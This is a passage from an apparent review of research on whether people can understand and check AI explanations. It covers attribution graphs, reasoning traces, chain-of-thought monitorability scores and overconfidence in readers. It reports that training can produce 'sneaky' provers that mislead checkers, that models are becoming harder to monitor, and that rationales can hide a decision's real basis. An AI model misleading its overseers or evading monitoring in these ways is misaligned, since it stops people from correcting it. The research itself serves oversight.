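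Rawshan and colleagues then simulated how readers would do with one to nine attributes and with one to 13 training cases. They present the results as hypotheses to test on people. Without explanations, the simulated readers did worse as attributes were added, and better with more training until the gains levelled off. With attribution scores, they did better with more attributes, and extra training made almost no difference.

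The prediction that nine scores are easier to use than five seems doubtful for real people. The simulated reader adds up every score without mistakes, whereas the students mostly looked at the longest bars. The housing experiments also suggest the opposite of this prediction, although people in them were reading the model itself rather than scores for each case.

### Diagrams of what happens inside a model

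The explanations so far describe a model through its inputs and outputs. An attribution graph describes the computation between them and is much larger. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method Anthropic used for its 2025 studies of Claude models.

A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. The researchers therefore train a second network to reproduce the output of the model's neurons using features, which more often match an idea people recognise. They penalise feature activity during training so that only a few features are active at a time. The networks they trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku had between 300,000 and 30 million features in total.

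They then put these features in place of the original neurons. In tests on a small 18-layer model, the substitute's most likely next word matched the original's only half the time. To study one prompt, the researchers add a correction for each error and hold fixed the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words it draws on. The substitute then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but may compute it differently.

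The graph has a node for each active feature, each word or part of a word in the prompt, each correction and each likely next word. The strength of the link from one feature to another is the first feature's activity multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. A feature's incoming links add up to its total input, so in principle a reader can trace all of its activity back to its sources.

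In practice there are too many links to follow. Around a hundred features are active on each word, and even a short prompt can produce millions of links. The researchers use a program to rank nodes and links by their influence on the output, both direct and through other nodes, and remove the weak ones. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explained. The remaining graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links. Ameisen and colleagues call this "too much information to interpret all at once".

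A person has to do the rest. In one example, the model completed the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" after the prompt had supplied the N, so the right answer was "DAG". For each feature, a researcher looked at the text that activates it and the words it makes more likely. Three features responded to the word "digital" in different forms and contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for this prompt, so the researcher merged the three into one labelled group. After more merging, the graph showed three main paths, one from each of the last three words, leading to features that make "DAG" more likely. The researchers checked the graph by suppressing one group at a time and seeing whether the others changed as expected.

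Building an interpretation for a single prompt takes a trained person one to two hours, according to Patel and colleagues. Birardi and Paulo (2026) estimate about two hours in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*. The two figures may not be independent, because Patel and colleagues take theirs from the companion study by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, and Birardi and Paulo credit theirs to a 2025 publication by Lindsey and others. Someone reading the finished diagram would presumably need less time than the specialist who interpreted it.

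A finished diagram is readable largely because the annotator has left out most of the graph. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", Birardi and Paulo studied a small open model's graph of 1,182 features. The public version that a person had annotated used 21 of these features, in five groups, which carried 30% of the influence from the prompt to the answer. Birardi and Paulo's automatic method used 458 features in eight groups and covered 53% of the influence.

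Every version of the graph leaves out some of the computation. The method holds attention fixed, so even a reader who understood the whole graph would not learn from it why the model attended to one word rather than another. In the acronym example, the word "National" appears to have almost no influence, and Ameisen and colleagues think this is because it acts mainly through attention.

### Letting a language model label the graph

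In 2025 Ameisen and colleagues found that labels written by people were more reliable than automatic ones, and that no automatic method could make all the groupings they needed. Several teams have since tried to automate this slow work.

Patel and colleagues have a language model describe each feature, sort the 50 most influential features into named groups, assign the remaining ones in batches, and finally merge or remove groups. Annotating a graph costs between a few cents and about 60 cents. The researchers scored the groups by giving a language model two tests. In the first, it read a group's description and had to pick the group's own feature from ten. It succeeded 67% of the time with groups made by people and 93% with groups from the full automatic version. In the second, it had to pick out text that activates the group's features, and the two kinds of group scored almost the same,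 at 82% and 83%. The second test is probably the fairer comparison, because the automatic method builds its groups from feature descriptions and the first test uses those same descriptions.

The number of groups barely changed as the method covered more of the graph. Human annotators made about seven groups per graph, with five features in each, and the full automatic version made about eight, with 26 in each. The diagram stays about the same size, but each label covers about five times as many features. Seven or eight linked groups are still more than most people can relate to one another in a single step.

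*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups features by which words in the prompt activate them and which answers they make more likely. One language model writes a description of each group, and a second predicts the group's behaviour from the description alone. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual behaviour. For eight groups in the Dallas example, descriptions of what activates a group scored about 0.78 whether a human expert or the language model wrote them. For descriptions of a group's effect on the output, the language model scored 0.81 and the expert 0.65. The language model had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers kept the best of its 20 attempts.

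The researchers also tested a prompt in which an impatient user asks about leftover pills. Without any intervention, 28% of the model's answers gave harmful medical advice. Suppressing a group labelled "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88%, as the label would suggest. But suppressing "medication safety deflection" reduced harmful answers to zero, and suppressing "unsafe pill advice framing" raised them from 28% to 56%, the opposite of what a reader would predict from those labels. The labels are easy to read, but in this example they would not have helped an overseer work out how to make the model safer.

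Birardi and Paulo also test their groups by changing the model rather than by asking a reader. They suppress the features for one state, strengthen those for another, and check whether the model now outputs the second state's capital. It did so for 73% of pairs of US states, compared with under 1% with random features. On other subjects, the success rate ranged from 78% of pairs for questions about which author wrote about a character to 19% for questions about who painted a picture.

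Checking whether an explanation is correct is easier when researchers already know the answer. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 84 small networks that other researchers had built to carry out known procedures, such as counting or sorting. The agents examined the parts of each network, formed hypotheses about them and tested these with experiments. The best agent identified the network's overall task correctly 83% of the time. Descriptions of individual parts were less reliable, and the best agent's averaged 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent could therefore give an overseer a correct summary of a network but a wrong account of how one of its parts works.

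People took part in these studies mostly as annotators and graders. Khan and colleagues had two people rate a sample of the agents' explanations against the known answers, to check whether the language models' grading was reliable. The two raters largely agreed with each other and with the language models. None of the four teams gave people a labelled graph and asked them to predict what the model would do next, and none tested them again a few weeks later.

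Patel and colleagues came closest to showing how an overseer might use automatic labels. They annotated graphs for 1,000 prompts from Wikipedia and had a language model choose ten for people to review. The reviewers found two interesting. In one, the prompt described a highway that "begins to follow the North", and features related to rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water. The model's next word was "Fork", and when the researchers let it continue, it wrote about the North Fork of the Flathead River.

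## Can readers use a language model's reasoning to check its answer?

Reasoning traces are easier to test on people than attribution graphs, because they are in ordinary language. An overseer mostly reads a trace to decide whether to accept the answer that follows it. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that people can often find a mistake in a short solution when its steps are clearly separated. The reasoning helps them much less when the problem is too hard for them to solve. Participants in all these experiments had the text in front of them, and nobody tested them again days or weeks later, so the results concern only immediate comprehension.

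### Finding a planted error

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested whether the format of a model's reasoning affects how well people can check it. They had GPT-5 solve arithmetic word problems, logic puzzles and factual questions that require combining several passages. It answered each problem in six formats: a direct answer, plain step-by-step text, a vote among five separate attempts, a plan that it then carried out, a series of smaller questions, and a completed general template for problems of that type.

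Of 140 problems, the researchers kept the 27 that GPT-5 got right in all six formats. They then changed some of the solutions so that each contained one error, either a miscalculation or a false premise. Fifty people recruited through announcements in university classes checked the solutions. For each one, they picked the faulty step, said there was no error, or said they could not tell.

| Format | Located the error | False alarms on correct solutions | Chose it as most helpful |
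|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 15 of 25 | 3 of 24 | 3 |
| Plain step-by-step text | 21 of 22 | 2 of 26 | 11 |
| Vote among five attempts | 30 of 41 | 13 of 104 | 0 |
| Plan, then execution | 12 of 21 | 5 of 26 | 13 |
| Smaller questions | 19 of 21 | 5 of 24 | 11 |
| General template | 12 of 23 | 4 of 23 | 7 |

The first column counts only readers who named a faulty step. With plain step-by-step text, 95.5% of them named the right step, and readers wrongly flagged 7.7% of correct solutions. With a plan followed by its execution, 57.1% named the right step, and readers wrongly flagged 19.2% of correct solutions. Readers were about equally likely to notice an error in either format (22 of 24 and 23 of 24), but they had more trouble locating it in the plan format. This may be because that format mentions the same operation twice, first as an intention and then as a calculation, so a reader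 can notice the error but point to the wrong place.

Lim and colleagues report no significance tests. The difference in locating errors is probably too large to be chance, but the difference in false alarms amounts to three readers. They also conclude that people's preferences do not match what helps them, but the evidence is mixed. The plan format was the most popular by only two votes. The smaller-questions format tied for second place and was nearly as good as plain text for locating errors. However, it produced the highest rate of false alarms, and more people named it than any other format as the one that helped them evaluate a solution critically.

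The task was also easier than an overseer's job. The solutions averaged fewer than four steps, and each participant saw the same problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without. Someone who had already read a correct version could notice that a later one disagreed with it. The random order spread this advantage across the formats, but an overseer usually has only one solution to read.

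On a separate problem, participants said which step mattered most to the answer. Their agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. People can apparently find a wrong number in a solution without agreeing on how the argument works.

Plain text did worse than interactive layouts in an earlier experiment. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 undergraduates four- to seven-step solutions to school maths problems. One group read the solutions as ordinary paragraphs. Three other groups saw the same reasoning in interactive layouts, which kept the problem and a summary of its numbers in a side panel, gave each quantity its own colour, and let readers move through the solution with buttons. One layout used text, another used simplified computer code, and the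 third used a diagram that linked each quantity to the next.

| Layout | Correct verdicts | Faulty step located | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three interactive layouts beat plain text on both measures of accuracy by statistically significant margins. Differences in time between individual layouts were not statistically significant. Zhou and colleagues print the same overall test statistic for verdicts, error location and time, which is probably a misprint, but the comparisons between pairs of layouts do not depend on it.

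The verdicts are hard to interpret because nine of every ten solutions contained an error. A participant who called every solution wrong without reading it would have scored 90%, higher than any group's average. Because so few solutions were correct, the experiment also shows little about how often people would reject good work. The results for locating the faulty step are better evidence, since a participant cannot find that step by calling every solution wrong.

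Plain text was the best format in Lim and colleagues' study and the worst in Zhou and colleagues' study, but the two teams varied different things. Lim and colleagues had the model reason differently for each format, so a plan added new material to read. Zhou and colleagues kept the reasoning the same and changed how it appeared on the screen. Lim's plain text also had numbered steps that readers could select from a list, which gave it some of the structure that Zhou's interactive layouts added. The results are consistent if readers benefit from separate steps with the facts of the problem in view, but not from extra layers of reasoning. That would agree with the research on working memory, though neither team measured working memory directly.

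### Judging answers that the reader cannot work out

Overseers are more likely to need a model's explanation when they cannot solve the problem themselves. To recreate that situation, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited high school graduates online and gave them maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but could rarely solve the problem. Each judged whether eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1 were correct, and earned a 25-cent bonus for every correct judgement. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong.

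The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer. Others also saw R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, or a rationale in which a second model argued that the answer was right. The last group saw a dual explanation, which gives the case for and against an answer.

To produce a dual explanation, the researchers give a model the problem and the proposed answer, and ask it for up to 250 words on why the answer might be correct and up to 250 on why it might not be. They compare this to asking reviewers of a scientific paper for both its strengths and its weaknesses, so that an editor can weigh them. Chenglei Si and colleagues had tried a similar format in 2024.

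One of the problems asked for the value of an integral, and R1 had correctly chosen π²/4 − 2. The case for the answer described a symmetry that simplifies the integral and then worked through the calculation. The case against listed places where the calculation could have gone wrong. For example, someone who evaluated one part as −1 instead of 1 would get π²/4 + 2, another of the options. A case against an answer can therefore tell the reader what to check even if it identifies no real mistake.

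A dual explanation could help with the loan report that omits the applicant's debt. The case for granting the loan would mention the high collateral and the listed sector. The case against would be useful if it pointed out that the debt figure is missing. It would give the overseer nothing to check if it said only that the model could have misread the application, which is possible with any application.

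| What the reader saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Rationale for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Dual explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and rationales persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right, and that only dual explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures support the claim about rationales, which raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. But full traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Readers of traces also judged the same share of answers correctly as readers of dual explanations, and summaries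 slightly improved judgments of both right and wrong answers.

Readers of the dual explanation were more cautious than readers of the full trace, accepting fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. This caution helps an overseer if approving a bad decision does more harm than sending a good one back for another look, but it hinders her if she has hundreds of mostly correct decisions to get through. Each percentage comes from only about 100 judgements by 25 people, so the difference between 54.2% and 46.9% amounts to about seven judgements and could easily be chance. Even the best groups were right only about 60% of the time, when guessing would get 50%.

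Which explanation helped most also depended on whether readers thought they could solve the problem. Those who said they might solve it with more time judged 64.0% of answers correctly with a dual explanation, 61.7% with the full trace and 47.4% with the answer alone. Those who said they could not solve it judged 58.9% correctly with the trace, 56.7% with the dual explanation and 46.7% with the answer alone. Readers who can do part of the work can probably check an objection themselves, while the others have to decide which of two plausible arguments to believe.

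After each problem, readers said whether the text had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes 83.0% of the time for rationales and 56.5% for full traces. The rationales were the least informative about R1's reasoning, because a different model had written them afterwards without seeing the trace. When readers found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and judged its correctness accurately 55.8% of the time. When they did not, they accepted 35.6% of answers and judged 66.7% accurately. Readers seem to have treated their sense of following the reasoning as evidence that it was correct.

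### How hard are raw traces to read?

Raw traces are much less tidy than the solutions in these experiments, because reasoning models often repeat themselves, abandon approaches and check the same step several times. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, compared how readable people found different traces with how useful those traces were for training smaller models.

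The study used questions about overlapping dates, such as which other employer a person worked for while at a certain university. Four groups of 25 people each read five examples of one kind of text: R1's raw trace, a summary of that trace, an explanation that another model wrote afterward, or a very short program-written trace that named the type of question and quoted the relevant fact. Readers scored each example from 1 to 5 on six statements, such as "I could follow each step in the reasoning without confusion", and then rated their mental demand, effort and frustration.

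| Text | Average readability (higher is better) | Average load (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw R1 trace | 3.39 | 4.59 |
| Summary of the trace | 4.48 | 2.43 |
| After-the-fact explanation | 4.28 | 2.50 |
| Program-written trace | 4.77 | 2.53 |

When the researchers trained small models on these texts, the order nearly reversed. Raw traces produced the most accurate models in all but one case, and the program-written traces produced the least accurate. Developers therefore have a reason to train on text that people find tiring, and they cannot assume that a trace that helps a model will also suit a reader.

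A score of 3.39 is still above the middle of the scale, so readers found the raw traces hard work but not incomprehensible. The questions were ones that a person could answer by comparing a few dates. Bhambri and colleagues' results show how the text felt to read, not how well people understood it, because the study did not ask anyone to find an error or predict an answer. A short summary may be easy to read but leave out the detail a reader needs to notice a mistake.

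A language model can also give a right answer after false reasoning, so an overseer who finds a false step may be wrong to reject the answer. Bhambri and colleagues trained small models on deliberately false traces followed by correct answers, and the models learned to produce the same pattern. On one set of questions, a model gave a right answer after a wrong trace in about 71.5% of cases. Readers appear to assume that errors in the reasoning affect the answer. In Lim's experiment, participants who named a faulty step said 148 times out of 153 that it affected the final answer. Bhambri's small models had unusual training, so the 71.5% figure does not show how often this happens with commercial models, which may depend more on their written steps for hard problems.

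### What a legibility score measures

Tests with people are slow, so developers usually track whether a model's reasoning is becoming harder to read by having another model score it. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) published the scoring instructions they use at Google DeepMind. Monitorability is how well a person or program could detect misbehaviour by reading the model's reasoning.

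Under the instructions, a language model gives each trace two scores from 0 to 4. Legibility depends on whether "a typical, unaided human" could follow the reasoning, and whether it is in the same language as the question. Coverage depends on whether the trace contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. A detour or a mistake does not lower the legibility score as long as a person could follow it. The loan report that leaves out the debt figure would probably get full marks for legibility, but should lose marks for coverage.

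The researchers scored only hard problems that the model had solved, because on easy ones a model may not need to write down its reasoning. To check the method, they damaged good reasoning traces, for example by encoding them, switching languages every few words or deleting important steps, and the scores fell as expected. They then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate five reasoning models, which all scored at least 97% for legibility and 95% for coverage. DeepSeek R1 scored 99.2% for legibility.

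These scores are hard to reconcile with the ratings from human readers, who found R1's traces the least readable of four kinds of text even on simple questions. The two studies used different problems, and the rubric deliberately ignores length and repetition, which probably account for much of the effort people reported. Some of the scored problems came from graduate-level science tests, and a typical person without help could not follow a correct solution to many of those, however clearly the model wrote it. The rater, a language model with unusually broad knowledge, seems to have judged whether the text was intelligible to a reader who already had the necessary knowledge.

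A high score is therefore good evidence that a trace is in a human language, is not gibberish and does not skip large parts of the argument. Developers can also use the same rater to score each new model and notice when one starts to write differently. The score does not measure how long a person would need to understand the trace, whether she would find an error, or whether she would remember the argument later. Emmons and colleagues present the method as an early warning and tested it without human readers. They advise developers not to train models to raise the score, because a model could learn to score higher without becoming easier to monitor.

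Another method replaces the rater's opinion with a weaker model's performance. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave small models the beginning of a stronger model's reasoning trace and had them finish the problem. They repeated this with longer portions and averaged the small models' accuracy across all of them. A trace scores well if weaker models can finish the problem from even part of it. To check that the small models were not simply copying an answer that appeared early in the trace, the researchers removed the portions containing it, and the rankings stayed similar.

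The researchers compared 12 openly available models on about 84,000 traces. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, came 11th, perhaps because its short traces left out steps that a weaker reader needed. Kimi K2 Thinking came first and DeepSeek R1 third, though both wrote long and repetitive traces. The scores predicted how well small models could judge whether a maths solution was correct. They did not predict this for graduate-level science once the researchers controlled for length, probably because small models lack the facts needed to check the claims.

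R1's traces score near-perfectly on the rubric and are among the best for weaker models, but they are the worst of four options for people. Repetition may help explain the difference. A small model has the whole text available and does not get tired, so repeating a result can only help it. A person has to work out whether the repeated line is new, and may lose track of the argument while doing so. Roytburg and colleagues did not test human readers, and they accept that legibility for people could differ from what they measured.

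### What developers disclose

Outside researchers often cannot repeat these measurements on the strongest commercial models, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generally show users only summaries. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy examined what these three developers had published up to mid-October 2026. They looked for five kinds of information:

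- whether qualified outsiders can see raw traces and relevant details of the model's design
- how easily a human could follow the traces, on a standard rubric
- whether the traces match the model's actual computation
- how many harmful actions escape the monitoring system
- how much better monitors perform with the traces than with the model's actions alone

No developer reported all five, but each was reported by at least one. Most of the figures come from the companies' private tests, which outsiders cannot repeat. The companies also use different methods, so readers cannot easily compare the figures. Davies and Bearman recommend that evaluators working inside the companies, or an independent verification body, repeat the audit with fuller access.

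The companies have also reported that monitoring is getting harder. OpenAI wrote that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". The model can also complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, though it called the traces legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. A trace can therefore stay readable while containing less of the reasoning, and an overseer could not tell this from how easily she followed the text.

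None of the five kinds of information requires a test with human readers. Davies and Bearman let developers choose their methods so that they can adopt better ones as they appear. A company could meet the legibility recommendation with a score from another model, without finding out whether its staff can follow the traces or spot mistakes in them.

### Training models to write checkable reasoning

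Developers could also train models to write reasoning that others can check. In the best-known attempt, from 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on school maths problems. They had found that training a model only to get the right answer could make its solutions harder for people to check. Their method, a prover-verifier game, sets a strong model that writes solutions against a smaller model that judges them.

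In each round of the game, the researchers first train the small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution is correct. They then train the strong model, the prover, in two roles. It earns a reward for getting the verifier to accept correct solutions in the helpful role and wrong solutions in the sneaky role. In the next round, the verifier trains on the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, and becomes harder to fool. The helpful prover then has to write solutions that a careful but less capable reader can recognise as correct.

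Kirchner and colleagues then had people judge the solutions under a time limit. As training went on, people became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions, so writing for a small model had also made the text easier for humans to check. They became less accurate at judging the sneaky ones, so the same training can produce a model that is good at misleading people. The problems were short, and the participants judged each solution while reading it.

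The method also limited gains in accuracy. A model trained only for correct answers improved about twice as much as one that also had to convince the verifier. Researchers call this loss the legibility tax. It gives developers a reason not to use the method, because their models would be less accurate than those of competitors who don't use it.

A 2026 proposal divides the work between two models to try to avoid the loss of accuracy that comes from training a model to write checkable solutions. The first model trains only to solve problems. The second, a translator, learns to rewrite the finished solution so that a weaker verifier can check it, while keeping the same answer. The solver loses no accuracy because its training never includes the verifier.

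The translated solution would give an overseer an after-the-fact rationale. This may not matter when checking a proof or a calculation, since a valid argument supports the answer whoever wrote it. It matters more in the loan example, because a translator could write a clear argument from income and collateral for a decision that the model had based on postcode. The 2026 researchers used models as verifiers and did not test the translated solutions on people, so it is not yet known whether readers would find them easier to check.

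## Can readers tell whether they have understood?

An overseer has to decide when to stop reading. If she feels she has understood the explanation, she judges the output. Otherwise, she rereads the explanation or asks a colleague. This works only if the feeling is accurate, and there are signs that it may not be. For example, the format that Lim's participants liked best was among the worst for locating errors. Long before language models existed, psychologists found similar gaps between how well people felt they understood something and how well they actually did.

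### Writing out how a zipper works

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, psychologists at Yale, gave the best-known demonstration in 2002. They asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood everyday devices such as a zipper, a flush toilet and a cylinder lock. For several of the devices, people then wrote the fullest step-by-step account they could of how each one worked, and rated their original understanding again. Next they answered a question that required understanding the device, such as how to pick the lock, and rated themselves once more.

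People rated their understanding lower after trying to write an explanation of how a device such as a zipper works. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. Ratings fell much less, or not at all, when the researchers asked about capital cities, film plots or procedures such as cooking a dish, so the overconfidence was not a general tendency to boast. People can tell whether they know a capital by trying to name it. They seldom try to explain a zipper, and when they look at one they can work out some of the mechanism on the spot and easily mistake that for having known it already.

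An overseer with an explanation on her screen is in much the same position. While she can see the loan rule, she can look up the answers to most questions about it, and she gets no sign of how many she could answer without it.

### Why easy reading feels like learning

A judgment of learning is a person's prediction of whether she will remember something. In 2008 Matthew Rhodes and Alan Castel showed people words one at a time, some in large type and some in small, and asked how likely they were to recall each one later. People expected to remember the words in large type better, but they recalled about as many of those in small type.

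The usual explanation for why people expect to remember large type better is fluency, or how easily a person takes something in. Text that is easy to read feels familiar, and readers treat that feeling as a sign that they will remember it. But in 2014 Michael Mueller and colleagues found that people did not process words in large type any faster, and argued that people simply believe large type is more memorable. Under both explanations, readers judge their memory by how the page looks, so a well-formatted report could mislead an overseer about how much they will remember.

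People also neglect time when they predict how much they will remember. Asher Koriat and colleagues reported in 2004 that people expected to recall about as many word pairs after a week as others expected to recall after a few minutes, although actual recall fell steeply. People asked about several delays together did predict some forgetting. People know that memories fade, but they seem not to apply this to what they have just read unless something reminds them to. Both experiments used words or word pairs, so applying the results to a report on a loan model is an inference.

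### Estimating one's own score

The most direct evidence on machine explanations comes from *Explaining Too Much?* by Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), who registered their predictions before collecting data. They gave 559 people ten reasoning problems in the style of the American law school entrance test and required them to consult an AI assistant at least once per problem. One group saw only the assistant's answer, another saw its full reasoning trace and could then press a button to see the answer, and a third saw a summary of the reasoning with the answer. The researchers chose five problems that the AI got right and five that it got wrong, so anyone who always copied it would score five.

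Afterwards, participants estimated how many problems they had solved correctly. They expected a bonus if the estimate was exactly right, so they had a reason to be honest.

| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved (out of 10) | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Own estimate | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
| Trust in the AI (out of 5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |

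Readers given summaries solved about as many problems as readers given no reasoning, but summaries raised trust by about 0.2 points. Full traces raised trust by a similar amount, but readers given them solved fewer problems. All three groups thought they had solved about eight, so the readers given full traces overestimated their scores the most.

People's score estimates also barely distinguished strong participants from weak ones. Within each group, estimated and actual scores correlated at about 0.1 or lower, which is not significantly different from zero. Confidence in single answers was slightly more informative. On a 100-point scale, people were five to seven points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. But their average confidence was above 80, and they got only 55% to 62% of the answers right.

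Fernandes and colleagues combined these two weaknesses in a Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), averaged over all the answers. Lower is better, and someone who put 50% on every answer would score 0.25. The three groups scored 0.29, 0.34 and 0.30, so by this measure they would have done better to put 50% on every answer.

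People who said they planned, monitored and evaluated their thinking when working with AI overestimated themselves slightly more than others did. An organisation that picked its overseers with a questionnaire about these habits could therefore end up with reviewers who were more confident but no more accurate.

The finding that full traces do harm is less certain than the others. GPT-5 does not show its full reasoning, so the full-trace group used a smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b. The two models had the same score on these problems, but the smaller one may write more confusingly. The comparison between summaries and bare answers does not have this problem, because both of those groups used GPT-5. All the participants had AI help, so the experiment cannot show how much of their overconfidence came from the AI. They also estimated their scores, which is related to judging how well they had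 understood the explanation but not the same.

Participants' comments suggest how the traces misled them. In the full-trace group, 35% mostly took the model's answer, and another 31% let the trace guide them through the problem. One of those guided by the trace wrote that the model had "increased my confidence in selecting the right answer". Only 21% worked out their own answer and then compared it with the model's reasoning, which might have shown them a gap in their understanding.

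### What a clear explanation leaves out

A reader can also understand everything an explanation states and still be wrong about how far it applies. Xuan, Small and colleagues tested this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, with 200 people and two simple models whose workings the researchers knew completely. Each participant saw one of the models explained in four ways: its structure, a picture of which inputs lead to which decision, a ranking of how much each feature matters, and the smallest change to the input that would alter the decision (a counterfactual). For each explanation, they judged one statement that it supported and one that went beyond it, and said how confident they were.

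Participants understood the ranking and the picture best, but they also drew the most unfounded conclusions from them. When a conclusion followed from the explanation, participants who recognized this were more confident than those who did not, but when it did not follow, participants who wrongly thought it did were more confident than those who saw that it didn't.

An accurate ranking for the loan model would put income first, with collateral, sector and debt well behind. But if an applicant has a low income, high collateral and a business in a listed sector, debt alone decides the case. An overseer who understood the ranking could still easily conclude from it that debt hardly matters to this applicant, and she would have no reason to feel unsure.

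### Who gains from an explanation

The evidence is mixed. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension of radiology reports* (Genc, Ahsen and colleagues, 2025), 4,302 online workers read excerpts from radiology reports and decided whether each described something normal or abnormal. Some had no help, some saw an AI's prediction, and some saw the prediction with an explanation. Explanations improved performance, especially when the AI was confident or the reader was unsure.

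Explanations also made readers more likely to correct a wrong first impression, even when the AI was wrong too. Genc and colleagues had predicted this. If an AI agrees with a reader's mistake but gives a weak reason, the reader may notice the weakness and reconsider. To notice it, readers need something to compare the reason with, and these readers had the excerpt in front of them.

Explanations can mislead readers who lack the knowledge to check them. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a study in *Nature Medicine* that showed images of skin lesions to primary care doctors and to people without medical training. When the AI was wrong, the untrained participants' accuracy fell by 21.1% if it gave a written explanation and by 14.6% if it gave only its answer. The explanations often made them more confident in the wrong diagnosis.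 The doctors were not significantly more accurate with explanations than with the answer alone, but their confidence matched their accuracy better, and the explanations were useful as a check on their own judgment.

Medical students seem to fall between these groups. *AI Transparency Paradox* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues) found that explanations raised the diagnostic accuracy of 257 students by 4.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when the AI was wrong. At those rates, explanations help on average when the AI is right more than about 52% of the time, but they still make its mistakes harder to catch.

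Expertise protects readers less when there are no clear facts to check. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose. The 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, screened 48 real proposals on global health. Some worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject, and some also saw a written rationale. Those with either kind of AI help were nine percentage points more likely to reject a proposal than those working alone. The rationale made no difference when GPT-4 cited objective criteria. On subjective criteria, evaluators followed the recommendation 12 points more often if it came with a rationale, and experts were as susceptible as everyone else.

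In a later conference paper on the same experiment, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), Lane and colleagues report that AI recommendations improved on unaided screening, but that adding rationales brought no further improvement. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes a newer version of the research in which only recommendations without rationales improved decisions. In that version, rationales led evaluators to reject substantially more proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced.

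The researchers attribute this partly to an illusion of explanatory depth. That is plausible, but the published results measure what evaluators decided, not how well they thought they understood the proposals. Evaluators might also follow a rejection because the rationale gives them something to say if anyone challenges it. The mouse-tracking data suggest that some evaluators were checking the recommendations. When GPT-4 recommended rejection on objective grounds, evaluators who clicked around more were more likely to overrule it, especially if they had a rationale to examine.

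### Checks that expose the gap

An overseer's claim to have understood an explanation is evidence only to the extent that people who understood it make that claim more often than people who didn't. In the law-test experiment, confidence in right and wrong answers differed by about six points out of 100. If an overseer ticks a box marked "I have read and understood this" on a sign-off form, the bank can probably conclude little more than that she read to the end.

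Writing the explanation out from memory takes a few minutes and can reduce overconfidence, as the zipper experiment shows. The wording of the request matters, though. In 2013, Philip Fernbach and colleagues found that people's confidence in their understanding of government policies fell further when they explained step by step how a policy would work than when they listed their reasons for supporting or opposing it. A bank that asks an overseer "Why did you approve this loan?" may therefore get a fluent answer without changing the overseer's confidence. It would be better to ask how the model gets from the application to the decision.

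An overseer who checks her understanding by writing in private has to notice her own mistakes. If she wrongly believes that high collateral always makes up for low income, she can write that down without hesitation and think she has understood the rule. Someone else has to compare what she wrote with the rule.

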